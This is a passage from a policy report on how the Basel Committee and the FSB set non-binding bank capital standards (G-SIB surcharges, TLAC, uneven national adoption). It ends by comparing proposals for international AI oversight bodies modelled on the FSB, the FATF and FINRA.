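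| Average | | 350 |

The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because it found that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments or safekeeping. All the scores are relative, so a bank can move up the ranking only because its competitors have shrunk.

A bank with a score of at least 130 is a G-SIB, and the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* set the additional common equity requirement for each bucket. The Committee fixed the thresholds using data from the end of 2012, and they still apply. The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026, with the banks distributed as Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reported:

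| Bucket | Score | Surcharge, % of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0 | 16 |

The 29 banks are the same as in 2025. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in bucket 4. The Committee keeps bucket 5 empty as a deterrent. If a bank reached bucket 5, the Committee would add a sixth bucket with a surcharge of 4.5%. Five of the banks are Chinese and state-owned, so China's authorities take part in a system that imposes extra requirements on their own banks.

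Only two banks changed buckets this year. BNP Paribas moved up, raising its surcharge to 2%, and Japan's MUFG moved down to 1% (Walker, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, 2026). A higher surcharge takes effect fourteen months after the November announcement, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), so BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet the higher requirement. A reduction normally applies at once.

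Supervisors can depart from the scores in exceptional cases, and the Committee has tried to stop them from using this to favour their own banks. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose lowering a bank's requirement than to propose raising it, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose raising it. The Committee sends its recommendations to the FSB, which makes the final decision together with the national authorities.

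### What the bank has to do

The example bank's score of 350 puts it in bucket 3. If it has risk-weighted assets of €1,000 billion, its surcharge is €20 billion of common equity. At a score of 329, the surcharge would be €15 billion. A single point can therefore change the surcharge by €5 billion, which helps to explain why banks trim their balance sheets around reporting dates.

The bank must also meet a requirement that the FSB wrote itself. Capital is supposed to keep a bank from failing. Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) is for a bank that fails anyway, and consists of capital plus long-term debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares. Under the standard that the FSB (2015) announced, TLAC must equal at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, after a first step of 16% in 2019. The bank's minimum capital can count towards the 18%, but its buffers come on top, as the FSB's *Overview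 of the post-consultation revisions to the TLAC Principles and Term Sheet* (2015) makes clear. The full requirement, leaving aside any national additions, looks like this:

| Layer | % of risk-weighted assets | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum common equity | 4.5 | 45 |
| Other capital, to reach the 8% minimum | 3.5 | 35 |
| Further loss-absorbing debt, to reach 18% | 10.0 | 100 |
| Conservation buffer (common equity) | 2.5 | 25 |
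| G-SIB surcharge (common equity) | 2.0 | 20 |
| Total | 22.5 | 225 |

TLAC must also equal at least 6.75% of total exposures, or about €152 billion here, which the bank easily meets.

If the bank loses €100 billion, the loss wipes out its €90 billion of common equity and €10 billion of its other capital. Without the additional debt, only €25 billion would be left to support a bank with €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the government would probably have to supply the rest. With the debt, the authorities can turn the remaining €125 billion into new shares over a weekend, which regulators call a bail-in. The former bondholders then own the bank, which has an equity ratio of about 12.5%, and depositors can use their accounts on Monday.

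It is uncertain whether governments will be willing to do this to a G-SIB. Credit Suisse was on the list and had loss-absorbing debt when it ran into trouble in March 2023, which gave the Swiss authorities the option of a bail-in that governments had lacked in 2008. They cancelled one class of the bank's bonds, but instead of carrying out the planned bail-in, they arranged a takeover by UBS and backed it with public guarantees.

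The FSB's standard was also negotiated. The draft of November 2014 proposed a minimum between 16 and 20%. Of the 62 responses, 45 came from financial firms or their associations. Several respondents opposed requiring a third of the minimum to be long-term debt, and the FSB left this as an expectation. Most also objected to an open-ended exemption for banks from emerging economies, which at the time meant three Chinese banks. The FSB replaced the exemption with a requirement that these banks reach 16% by 2025 and 18% by 2028.

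Studies by the FSB, the Basel Committee and the BIS estimated that the standard would raise the interest rate on an average loan by about 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. They estimated that it would cost less than 0.03% of GDP a year and bring a benefit of 0.15% or more. These institutions were promoting the standard, and the benefit depends on how many crises it prevents, which is hard to estimate. Still, the cost figures suggest that the banks could adjust without much difficulty.

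A G-SIB must also work with its home and foreign supervisors to plan for its own failure, and meet stricter expectations on risk management. Countries can go beyond the common minimums. Using 2025 data, the BIS found that total required capital for G-SIBs averaged almost 12% of risk-weighted assets in the least demanding jurisdiction and almost 17% in the most demanding. The example bank's 12.5%, which excludes the extra debt, is near the bottom of that range.

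### A coordinator beside a standard setter

Both bodies had a role in making the rules for G-SIBs. The Basel Committee had the data and the specialists to score banks and set a surcharge. But closing a failed bank can involve public money, changes to insolvency law and foreign courts, which concern finance ministries and legislatures as much as supervisors. The FSB had finance ministries as members and the G20 leaders as sponsors, so it was the more natural place to agree on TLAC.

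The FSB's breadth also makes its agreements harder to carry out. Officials on the Basel Committee mostly work for institutions that write or enforce bank rules, but FSB recommendations can concern insurers, funds or cryptoassets, and the responsible authority may not have taken part in the discussions. American insurance regulators, for example, are state officials with no seat on the FSB. Political sponsorship is also less steady than a technical mandate, because the G20 presidency passes to another country each year and the FSB adjusts its programme to the new president's requests.

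Critics often say the FSB is too weak. The Brookings paper pointed out that if the FSB remained a network, implementation would inevitably depend largely on its members. Quarles, who once led the FSB and is unlikely to be biased against it, found a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation" in recent years.

The G20 created the FSB to coordinate. That is the first purpose in its charter, and Quarles describes its "unique value" as bringing together authorities from different sectors and countries to find recommendations they can all support. A body with powers to compel its members would have needed a treaty, which the United States and China probably would not have signed. But this answers only part of the criticism, because the charter also gives the FSB the job of promoting implementation. When members agree to something and then fail to do it, the FSB is falling short of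 its own mandate. Quarles recommended better monitoring and support and did not ask for binding powers.

The FSB's record with TLAC shows that it can succeed without them. By the time of the FSB's *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019), all 23 banks subject to the first deadline had met it. The standard set a numerical minimum for a short, published list of banks with only a handful of home regulators, so any failure would have been easy to spot. The recommendations on investment funds apply to thousands of firms and leave much more to judgement, which is probably one reason progress there has been slower.

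## What makes rules without legal force bind, and how far do they?

The FSB could not make any country impose its requirement for loss-absorbing debt, yet every bank subject to the first deadline met it. American officials helped to write the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, but the United States still has not put them into force. Neither standard was legally binding, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards in national governments and the markets.

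### Regulators who can write the rule themselves

Many countries adopt Basel standards because the officials who agree to them have the power to apply them. Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, sets capital requirements through guidelines that need no vote in Parliament. It put most of the 2017 package into effect in early 2023, almost on schedule, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating their bill.

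The same power lets a supervisor change its mind quickly. Canada was raising its output floor in steps towards the agreed 72.5%, but in February 2025 its supervisor stopped at 67.5% until further notice because other countries were so far behind. For the bank in the Basel Committee's example, with risk-weighted assets of 140 under the standard method, that means a floor of 94.5 instead of 101.5, and minimum capital of about 7.6 instead of 8.1.

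### Access to foreign markets

Market access conditions give countries a reason to adopt standards that their own regulators did not help write. The best-known condition followed the fraud at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). BCCI had its holding company in Luxembourg, a major subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and its managers in London, so no supervisor oversaw the whole group. It had also secretly gained control of a large bank in Washington. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991.

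Congress responded that December with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Since then a foreign bank has needed the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch in the United States, and the Fed must generally find that the home supervisor oversees the bank's worldwide business. In 1992 the Basel Committee published minimum standards that allowed host countries to restrict or refuse a bank whose home supervisor did not meet them.

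No Chinese bank won approval for a new American branch under the Act until China Merchants Bank did in 2007. In 2012 the Fed found for the first time that a Chinese bank passed the full test of consolidated supervision, when it let the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China buy most of a small American bank. In the meantime China had created a separate banking regulator and introduced an 8% capital requirement modelled on the Basel accord. The Fed also compares an applicant's capital with the Basel minimum in its decisions. But at the same time China was preparing its state banks to sell shares to foreign investors, so it would probably have wanted respectable capital ratios anyway.

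The European Union applies pressure through risk weights. An EU bank may use the favourable weights for lending to a foreign bank only if the European Commission has decided that the borrower's home country has equivalent supervision. Otherwise it must treat the borrower as an ordinary company. For a three-month loan of €100 million to a sound but unrated foreign bank, the weight with an equivalence decision is typically 20%, and the lender needs €1.6 million of capital at the 8% minimum. Without a decision, the weight is usually 100% and the lender needs €8 million. The lender will try to pass the cost on, which gives the borrower a reason to lobby its own government for Basel rules.

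Such conditions put the most pressure on countries whose banks want to expand or borrow abroad and whose own markets matter less to others. They put little pressure on the United States, because no large financial centre is likely to shut out JPMorgan Chase over American rules that lack part of the 2017 package.

### What lenders and investors notice

Banks borrow from one another every day, and a lender with doubts about a foreign bank can charge more or stop lending. In the 1990s, Japanese banks reported capital ratios above the 8% minimum, but lenders suspected them of hiding bad loans. From 1995, Japanese banks often had to pay more than other banks for short-term dollars. At the worst moments the difference was about one percentage point, or $100 million a year on borrowing of $10 billion.

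Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found in *Determinants of the Japan Premium* (2001) that concrete steps, such as injecting public money into the banks, lowered the premium in these episodes, while announcements by the Japanese government did little. Lenders were charging the banks more because they were weak, and gave little weight to the official capital ratio.

Rating agencies also don't rely only on the official figures. S&P calculates its own capital ratio for banks, using its own risk weights, partly to compare banks from countries with different rules. A strong bank may therefore borrow cheaply even if its country ignores part of Basel III, and model regulations may not make borrowing cheap for a weak bank.

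Formal compliance probably matters more where outsiders know little else. A foreign bank deciding whether to handle dollar payments for a small West African bank is unlikely to send people to inspect the smaller bank's loans, but it can easily check which Basel standard that bank's country applies.

### The IMF and the World Bank

The IMF has the most influence when a country needs its money. South Korea borrowed from it in December 1997 and promised a timetable for its banks to meet the Basel minimum. At the end of that year, 12 of its 26 commercial banks had capital ratios below 8%. In June 1998 the government closed five of them and let the other seven continue on condition that they restructured. The 8% minimum thus helped determine which Korean banks survived, although Korea had taken no part in the Basel Committee's decision to set it.

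Most countries face milder pressure. Since 1999 the IMF and the World Bank have run the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which experts compare a country's supervision with the Basel Committee's Core Principles, a general standard for bank supervisors. Under the Core Principles, a country need not adopt the latest capital rules, but its internationally active banks should meet the applicable Basel minimum. Governments can decline to publish the detailed assessment results.

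The United States did not have an IMF stability assessment until 2009–10, after its banks had set off a global financial crisis. The IMF has since made regular assessments mandatory for the members with the largest financial sectors. A poor result carries no automatic penalty, and a government that does not expect to borrow can disregard it.

### Grades from other members

The Basel Committee began its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme in 2012. A team of officials from other members compares a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text and estimates how much each deviation affects banks' capital ratios. The Committee then publishes a report with one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

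These peer reviews have been good at removing small deviations. Regulators in China and Switzerland, among others, amended their rules during the assessments, and both countries received the top grade in 2013. Adding a missing clause is easy for a regulator and spares it public criticism from colleagues it will meet again in a few months.

The EU's deviations had stronger political support. In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's rules materially non-compliant, the lowest overall grade any member has received for its risk-based capital rules. The assessors found eight of the rulebook's 14 parts compliant and four largely compliant. They graded the rules on derivatives most harshly. Basel III requires capital against the risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, but the EU had exempted contracts with non-financial companies, pension funds and governments.

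The EU also cut the capital that banks needed for loans to small and medium-sized firms by about 24%. A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 75% requires €60,000 of capital at the Basel minimum. The EU's cut reduced that to about €45,700.

Despite the bad grade, the EU kept the derivatives exemption, and in 2019 it extended the discount to larger loans and added a similar one for infrastructure projects. National governments and the European Parliament wanted cheap credit for small firms. Other countries did not retaliate, and European banks kept their branches in New York.

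The United States received a grade of "largely compliant" in the same month. One of its worst marks was for securitisations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell as securities. The Basel text relied on credit ratings to set their risk weights, but in 2010 Congress had ordered regulators to remove such ratings from their rules, so American supervisors could no longer apply the method they had agreed to in Basel.

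The grades also assess what the rules require, and banks that follow the same rules can still calculate very different amounts of capital. In 2013 the Committee published a comparison of large banks' risk estimates for the same hypothetical borrowers. Differences between the banks' internal models could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points.

FSB members also review one another. Some reviews examine one country and others compare all members on one subject, but they do not end in a single grade. In October 2026 the FSB published a review of public backstops, meaning government money that can keep a failed bank running while the authorities restructure it. The FSB's *Reports to the G20* summarizes the review by saying that members have more work to do, which is harder for a newspaper to use than a failing grade.

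### Who adopts the standards, and what they adopt

More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 accord, although only twelve had negotiated it. In *Compliance and International Soft Law* (2002), one of the first statistical studies of why, Daniel Ho tested which political and economic characteristics of over 100 countries predicted whether they had implemented the accord. Domestic institutions helped to explain the pattern, so foreign pressure cannot be the only cause. But it is hard to separate causes that occur together in such a comparison. For example, a country with capable regulators may attract more foreign banks and also adopt the accord for its own reasons.

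The later standards were much harder for poorer countries to apply. The 1988 accord was about 30 pages long and used five risk weights. Under Basel II, a regulator that let banks use internal models needed staff who could check them. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz, 2017) used surveys of regulators outside the Committee and found that adoption was widespread but selective. Countries with less developed financial sectors generally adopted less, and many regulators adopted the simpler methods but left out the internal models.

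Jones and Zeitz returned to the subject in *Regulatory Convergence in the Financial Periphery* (2019), asking why a poor country would adopt rules designed for much larger banking systems. They emphasised links between countries. A local bank that wants to open an office abroad has to reassure the supervisor there, and a regulator with many foreign-owned banks needs to work with their home supervisors. Both tasks are easier if the country uses the Basel standards. If Jones and Zeitz are right, wide adoption is good evidence that staying out puts a country at a disadvantage, but weak evidence that the rules suit the countries that adopt them.

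Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) examines how far Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand complied with Western standards after the Asian crisis of 1997–98. Investors and international institutions were pressing these countries to adopt the standards. Walter found a good deal of "mock compliance", in which a government adopts a rule and then lets firms or supervisors disregard it. He argued that this is most likely when outside pressure is strong, real compliance would hurt powerful domestic interests and foreigners cannot easily observe whether the rule is followed.

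Supervisors have many ways to let a bank report more capital than it has. Suppose a bank has equity of 8 and loans of 100, all weighted at 100%. Borrowers who owe 5 will never repay. If the supervisor makes the bank write off the 5, its equity falls to 3 and its capital ratio to about 3.2%. If the supervisor lets the bank lend those borrowers the money to pay their interest, their loans still look sound and the bank reports 8%. The regulations are the same in both cases, so an assessor who read only the regulations would not see the difference.

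Rich countries have done this too. Around 2000, Japanese banks counted expected tax savings as capital. They planned to get these savings by setting past losses against future profits, so the savings were worth nothing unless the profits came. In May 2003 the auditors of Resona, one of the country's largest banks, refused to accept as much of these savings as the bank had claimed. Resona's capital ratio fell to about 2%, half of what Japan required of banks without foreign business, and the government had to put in almost ¥2 trillion.

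### The FSB reviews its members

In 2025, under South Africa's presidency, the G20 asked for a wider check on its reforms. The interim review that Quarles led for the FSB found uneven progress. Reforms to derivatives markets were largely complete, and the remaining work was in countries with a small share of trading. Banks had gone further than insurers and fund managers in applying the FSB's principles on pay. Some countries still lacked legal powers or funding arrangements for closing a large bank in an orderly way. Several members worried that the delays and national differences in implementing Basel III could themselves create risk.

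Quarles chose to establish the pattern first and leave the reasons for later. He was an outsider, but the four officials who worked with him came from the FSB's own plenary. The review could note that Basel III was unfinished, but it had no remit to advise the Basel Committee on its standards or monitoring.

When the FSB (2025) announced the review, it expected the final report to assess its monitoring tools. A second report followed in October 2026, and the FSB describes that report's subject as how the process of developing policy can help improve implementation. This focus is sensible because, if officials agree to recommendations that their governments lack the power or the will to carry out, closer monitoring will mostly document the failure in more detail.

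### The United States, 2023 to 2026

American regulators put most of the 2010 package into their rules in 2013, but they did not propose a rule for the 2017 reforms until July 2023. Their draft went beyond the Basel text. It covered all banks with at least $100 billion in assets, including some with little foreign business, and would have raised their common equity requirements by an estimated 16%. The Federal Reserve Board voted 4 to 2 in favor of the draft, with Michelle Bowman one of the two against.

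Home loans show how the draft differed from the international standard. For a mortgage of $300,000 on a house worth $400,000, the minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets would be:

| Rule | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US standard method | 50% | $12,000 |
| 2023 proposal | 50% | $12,000 |
| Basel standard | 30% | $7,200 |

Banks campaigned against the proposal in public, and politicians of both parties criticised it. In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, told Congress to expect "broad and material changes". Six months later Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version, which the agencies never formally issued. The increase for the largest banks would have been 9%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Donald Trump won the presidential election in November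 2024, and Bowman took over Barr's job the following year.

On 19 March 2026 the agencies rescinded the 2023 proposals and published new ones. According to an analysis of the drafts by the law firm Debevoise (2026), the agencies started from the existing American rules and adopted Basel treatments only if these improved the requirements, did not conflict with American law and were "appropriate for U.S. banking organizations." This approach departs sharply from the Committee's charter, which treats the standards as a minimum that members may exceed.

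The main draft is mandatory only for the nine largest and most international American groups, and other banks may opt in. It adopts the Basel weights for mortgages, so the loan in the example would need $7,200. It is stricter than Basel in some respects, such as replacing internal models for credit risk with standard weights and leaving out the special 85% weight for loans to smaller companies. It is looser in others. Basel lets countries that do not use credit ratings apply a 65% weight to loans to financially strong companies, but only if those companies have securities listed on an exchange. The American draft drops the listing condition.

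The agencies estimated the effect on the nine groups together with two related changes:

| Changes included | Total change in required common equity |
|---|---|
| Main capital proposal | +1.4% |
| Plus new G-SIB surcharge | −2.4% |
| Plus stress test changes | −4.8% |

Together, the changes would reduce the nine groups' required common equity from $860 billion to $818 billion. The first row is an average across groups that differ widely. Debevoise cited a standard deviation of about 8.7%, so some groups would probably need less capital even under the main proposal alone. Risk-weighted assets would fall by 18% for corporate lending and rise by 31% for trading.

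The part that implements Basel therefore raises requirements slightly, and the reductions come from easing American rules that were stricter than the international minimum. The Fed calculates the G-SIB surcharge with its own method, which set JPMorgan Chase's at 4.5% in 2025, compared with 2.5% for its bucket on the FSB's list. The stress test is also an American addition. Each year the Fed estimates how much the banks would lose in a severe recession and uses the results to set part of their capital requirements.

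The stress test changes are already final. On 30 September the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said it wanted to make the test more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile.

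The new capital rules were still drafts in early December. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote on them by the end of the year, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*. A vote may not settle when the rules start, because the agencies had proposed no starting date and had asked for suggestions. Banks' risk teams struggle to get resources for a project with no deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

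### Europe and Britain wait for Washington

The American delay has affected other members. The EU applied most of the 2017 package from January 2025, two years late, and will not apply the full output floor until 2030. It postponed the new rules on trading risk twice, to January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face them before their American competitors did. In January 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority delayed its start date by a year, citing uncertainty about American plans.

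| Jurisdiction | Start of the main 2017 reforms | Postponed or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Date agreed in Basel | January 2023 | |
| Canada | Early 2023 | Output floor paused at 67.5% in 2025 |
| European Union | January 2025 | Trading risk, moved to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | Internal models for trading risk, moved to January 2028 |
| United States | No date proposed | Fed vote expected in December 2026 |

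A common standard was supposed to end the fear of going first, but it can do so only if each member believes the others will apply it at about the same time. The largest member has given them little reason to believe that. Switzerland still went ahead and applied the whole package, including the trading rules, in January 2025. Regulators also continue to adjust to one another. In April 2026, Devasabai (2026) reported in *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* that Britain was studying the American and EU proposals before completing its own rules on trading models. The Bailey in the headline is David Bailey of the Bank of England, not Andrew Bailey of the FSB.

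### Erosion, or a floor that still holds?

Howard Davies, who once chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, believes that the standards are eroding, and recent events support his view. Members have missed their agreed deadline by years, Canada has stopped short of the full output floor, and American regulators now choose which parts of the Basel text to adopt. The EU has shown that a member can tolerate a bad grade for more than a decade. Each decision makes the next easier to defend at home, because a regulator can point to another country that has done less.

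The opposite reading is that the Basel standards still set a floor, and that governments are arguing mainly about how far above it to stay. Every member of the Committee has the core of the 2010 package in force, including the stricter definition of capital. Large international banks have common equity of 14.3% of risk-weighted assets, according to the BIS, compared with under 10% in 2011. Their equity has also grown relative to total assets, so more lenient risk weights cannot account for the whole increase. Even the American cuts would lower requirements that are now well above the international minimum, bringing them closer to it.

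The second reading fits the capital figures better, and the first fits the behaviour of governments. Both may be right for now, because banks can stay well capitalised for years after regulators lose interest in a common standard, just as they took years to build up capital after 2010.

A high capital ratio does not guarantee that a bank is safe. Credit Suisse reported common equity of 14.1% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022 and needed a rescue in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank in California failed the same month with a ratio of about 12%. The bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its equity, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

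The Fed exempted banks like Silicon Valley Bank from the Basel liquidity requirement in 2019, when Quarles was its vice chair for supervision. It later estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022. The exemption did not breach any Basel commitment, because the standards are for internationally active banks. But it suggests that the content of the rules matters, and that a country can weaken its banks' defences while formally complying with them.

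The Basel Committee tried to measure the effect of its own reforms in *Evaluation of the Impact and Efficacy of the Basel III Reforms* (2022). It found that banks had become more resilient since 2011, and that the improvement tended to be greater at the banks the reforms affected most. This is better evidence that the reforms worked than a rise in the average across all banks would be. But the most affected banks were also often the weakest at the start, so investors and national supervisors would have pressed them to raise capital even without the reforms. It is also hard to tell how much the reforms helped banks survive the pandemic in 2020, because governments supported their borrowers and central banks supplied large amounts of cash.

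Nobody can observe what the same governments would have required of their banks after 2008 without the Basel Committee. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with an agreement mainly because it requires little that they would not have done anyway. The 1988 accord partly fits this, since many banks already had capital ratios near 8%. Basel III required more, but it came after a crisis that had made most governments want stronger banks.

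A more revealing test would be a case where a powerful member goes below the minimum and the others have to decide whether to penalize its banks. The EU's exemption for derivatives is the nearest example. The other members published their assessment but took no further action.

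## Who has proposed a similar body for AI, and what exists already?

Since 2023, people from politics, central banking and the AI industry have pointed to financial regulation as a model for governing AI. Some want an international body like the Basel Committee or the FSB. The plan that got furthest in Washington in 2026 is instead based on an American regulator of stockbrokers, which works quite differently.

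### A stability board for AI

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) made an early proposal to copy the FSB, calling for a Geotechnology Stability Board. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman led the AI company Inflection at the time. They named their general approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential policy, in which authorities watch for risks to the whole financial system rather than to single banks.

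The Geotechnology Stability Board would be one of at least three new arrangements. It would try to prevent AI crises and respond to any that occurred, with support from national regulators and international standard setters. A scientific panel, like the UN's climate panel, would advise governments on AI's capabilities and risks. The United States and China would also borrow methods from arms control, perhaps with a third party monitoring chips and data centres.

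Bremmer and Suleyman would give AI companies a much larger role than banks have in the FSB. They argue that governments neither understand nor control AI, so companies should attend the summits and sign the agreements, although states would keep a final veto. Their proposed board would also deal directly with the largest developers, which they compare to systemically important banks. The FSB has a more distant relationship with those banks. JPMorgan Chase, for example, is on the FSB's list but has no seat there, signs no agreements, and deals with American supervisors over its capital.

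If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. The FSB cannot direct anyone. Bremmer and Suleyman say that the board's authority would rest on government support, but they don't specify what legal form this would take. A government would probably need a treaty or a new law before an international board could order a company on its territory to delete something. The order might also come too late. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked within days of its release in 2023, and people who have downloaded a model can keep running it after the original copy is deleted.

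Bremmer and Suleyman want the rules to apply in every country, because a single dangerous model from the least regulated country could do enormous damage. The Basel Committee has never come close to getting its rules applied that widely.

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) argues that macroprudential bodies operate largely above normal politics, because everyone recognises that financial stability is too important a public good to be left to politics. The fate of the 2017 Basel reforms in the United States suggests that normal politics does affect these bodies' work.

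### A central banker's suggestion

In a January 2024 interview, Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, suggested building on the experience of financial regulators. He called it remarkable that financial cooperation was continuing when cooperation in other fields was not. Prakash reported that he also considered it impossible to solve the problems posed by AI or climate change without a common international agreement. He did not say who should belong to an AI body or what it should be able to do. He seems to have been recommending cooperation in general more than any particular institution, and his role on the Committee gave him reason to think well of it.

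By 2023, people concerned about risks from AI were also studying the Basel accords, and some of the lessons are discouraging. The Committee took more than thirteen years to produce its first capital standard, so a similar body would not be a reliable way to slow AI development in the next few years. Its members had all seen banks fail, so they had a fairly clear idea of what they wanted to prevent. Bank capital also mainly protects against bad luck and bad judgement, whereas AI standards would have to deal with people who want to cause harm as well.

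The 1988 Basel accord was crude, and the Committee spent decades revising it, so a first AI standard could be useful without being very good. Voluntary standards could also help before governments are ready for anything stricter, because officials would get to know one another and learn to draft them together.

### The anti-money-laundering model

Shlomit Wagman proposes copying a different financial body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Wagman once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the FATF's risk group. *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) argues that finance is a better comparison than nuclear arms control, because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with sites and tests that other countries could identify, while private companies develop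 AI on commercial infrastructure.

Like the Basel Committee, the FATF works without a treaty, sets standards that have no legal force of their own, and has its members review one another. But a bad review from the FATF can have harsher consequences. The Basel Committee publishes its grades and takes no further action. The FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks may respond by checking payments to and from those countries more closely or by refusing them. In the worst cases, which have included Iran and North Korea, the FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures.

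Wagman's AI version would start with broad commitments on risks that governments already agree about. These would lead to criteria based on real-world results, because detailed technical instructions would be out of date within months. Panels of experts from the public and private sectors would then assess countries and companies. Those that met the criteria would gain trust, market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks that only a broader coalition, such as the G20, could keep up the pressure.

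One criterion might be that a model must not give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. A rule about technical processes might list the filters a developer has to install. Under Wagman's approach, the panel could instead test whether it could get such help from the model. The developer could then choose its own safeguards and change them as the technology changed. But the panel would need access to the model and detailed knowledge of biological weapons, and governments would not want to share that knowledge widely.

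The panels would go further than the two financial bodies, which assess countries and leave individual banks to national authorities. Wagman says the FATF has changed behaviour on a large scale, though imperfectly. Its influence is probably greatest over countries that depend heavily on foreign banks. In 2016 the FATF's assessors gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF did not put the country on a list. An AI body would need to be strict with the United States and China, because most of the leading developers are there.

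### OpenAI's global body

In May 2026 OpenAI expressed support for a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report, the body would likely develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policies on high-risk uses of AI. It would also give the American and Chinese governments a place to talk when their relations were bad.

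The newspaper compared the idea with earlier cooperation on nuclear safety and climate change rather than finance. The tasks would still suit a committee like Basel's, where American and Chinese officials already work on common standards. The main difference is that OpenAI would have the United States openly lead the body, whereas the Basel Committee gives no country a formal lead. Chinese officials may accept American influence in a committee of equals more readily than they would join an organisation led by the United States.

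### Hassabis and the American stockbrokers' regulator

In mid-2026 the US government began intervening in the release of AI models without a settled procedure. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

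On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a plan for a standards body that the industry would pay for and that would answer to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Developers would at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for a tendency to deceive. Once the tests had proved reliable, every model, whatever its country of origin, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

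Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how this kind of self-regulatory organisation works. Firms must join and fund it. It writes rules, examines its members and punishes violations. A government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and can reject or change its rules. A firm that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

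FINRA is very different from the Basel Committee. It regulates firms in one country, and its rules are legally binding on them. It can fine or expel a brokerage that breaks a rule, whereas the Basel Committee has no authority over any bank.

An American body for AI would therefore act as a national regulator. The United States could set one up without agreeing with Britain or China on how to test a model. Hassabis hopes an American system could become the foundation for international standards, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. The US–UK capital proposal of 1987 is a partial precedent, but the other countries had a say in the final accord.

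Under Thomas's version of the plan, foreign developers would have to obey the American rules but would have no votes or board seats. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the body had certified it, a market access condition much like the one the Federal Reserve applies to foreign banks. Thomas thinks this condition would work better with business customers than with individuals, who can get around blocks on a foreign service.

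In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) expect allies to be reluctant to let a body funded by American industry decide on international standards, and they propose reserving seats for allied governments. Google has suggested a different long-term solution, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises other countries' approvals.

Google's approach would probably need something like the Basel Committee. If Britain tested its developers' models for dangerous biological knowledge and another country tested only for hacking ability, a British regulator could not safely rely on the other country's approval. The two countries would first have to agree on a minimum set of tests, and then find a way to check that both were running them. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem when they had to decide how far to trust a foreign bank's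 home supervisor.

Hassabis's plan was well received. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" and that Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, preferred it to direct government regulation. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also praised it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

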